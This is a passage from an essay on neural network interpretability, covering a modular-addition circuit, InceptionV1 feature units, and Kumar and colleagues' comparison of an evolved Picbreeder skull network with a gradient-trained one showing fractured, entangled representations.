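The pattern places each number at a point on a circle, as on a clock face. On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Adding the angles gives 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, and 2 is the remainder when 14 is divided by 12. The network does the same on a circle with 113 positions. For inputs a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score based on

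cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers go round the circle. The cosine is 1 when c is the right answer. The network adds up the results for several values of k. They all reach 1 together at the right answer, and tend to cancel at the wrong ones. Researchers confirmed the explanation by removing parts of the network and checking the effect.

This program has regular behaviour and identifiable parts, but few people would have written it. The filter didn't force this structure, because the network had already passed the filter by memorising. According to the post, something in the learning process favoured the general method, and the experiment used heavy regularisation, meaning strong penalties on complicated settings. That fits the earlier evidence that a filter must be combined with a preference for simplicity to produce structure.

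The post's other main example is InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. One of its units responds to dogs' heads and gets its input from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. A unit for cars combines units for wheels, windows and car bodies. Many categories share simple detectors for edges and textures. Mayer expected matching parts like these, and they came from a network trained on photographs rather than on an artificial puzzle.

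The post concedes that such clean results are rare, but responds with a thought experiment. Neuroscientists study a microprocessor that runs video games. They can measure and disable single transistors, but they know nothing about software. They might find that one transistor helps to keep the score, draw a figure and play a sound, and conclude that the chip is a mess. But the chip is running an orderly program, at a level their tools can't measure.

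This is a good reason not to treat unreadable networks as proof of disorder. But someone could make the same argument about any network, however tangled, so it can't be evidence that the order exists. A fairer test would be to apply the same tools to two networks with the same output.

### Two networks that draw one skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues made this comparison in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). Each of their networks draws a single picture. The network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows the network's behaviour on every input it will get. Each hidden unit also produces a picture, so a person can see how the network builds the final one.

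One of the networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 pictures, picked those they liked, and received randomly altered versions. Kumar and colleagues put this network into a standard layered form without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from new random weights, to draw the same skull by gradient descent. Its picture looks identical to the first network's.

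The two networks are organized differently inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetric only in the final layer, and the earlier layers are a patchwork. Kumar and colleagues compare this patchwork to spaghetti code and call it fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity in several unconnected places, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other.

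Changing some single weights in the Picbreeder network opens and closes the skull's mouth or makes it wink. In the trained network, changing single weights distorts the picture without any clear meaning. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes these as two networks that look identical from the outside but respond differently when someone changes their insides. A filter that checks only outputs can't distinguish them, even if it checks every possible input.

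The microprocessor reply is weaker here, because the same tools found order in one network and not in the other. Kumar and colleagues got similar results when they looked for patterns across combinations of units and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. The tools may still be biased towards Picbreeder's networks, because its visitors chose pictures by eye and the tests rely on people recognising sensible changes by eye. The detailed evidence also covers only three pictures, all from networks that earlier researchers had found interesting.

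Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to the order in which features were discovered. Among the skull's ancestors on Picbreeder, symmetry came first, then something like a face, and only later a skull. Each new picture inherited what earlier ones had established. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture, so nothing required the symmetry to be settled before the details.

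Using evolution instead of gradient descent doesn't fully explain the difference. In a 2011 experiment, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley set the algorithm behind Picbreeder to reproduce existing Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, with no human choices along the way. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals. This fits Kashtan and Alon's finding that circuits were tangled when the goal stayed fixed. The skull is also limited evidence about undirected search, because Picbreeder's visitors had foresight, taste and a liking for symmetry.

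It is much less certain whether large language models are fractured in this way. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong all three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Such failures suggest that a model has separate mechanisms for one skill, but this evidence is indirect, and GPT-4's correct answers don't show that the mechanisms have merged.

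Studies that look inside networks give more direct evidence. A network trained on Othello moves kept track of the board, but partly through narrow rules. One such rule applies only when a player has just moved to a particular square and two particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Language models that do arithmetic also seem to combine many rough rules that each work in a limited range. The small network, by contrast, used a neat circular method, but it had a single task, few layers and strong penalties.

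More varied data might remove the patchwork. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, up to a vast number. At some point the network might find it easier to represent symmetry once than to relearn it for every skull. They think it equally possible that the network would add more patches while its errors kept falling. They had not yet run the experiment.
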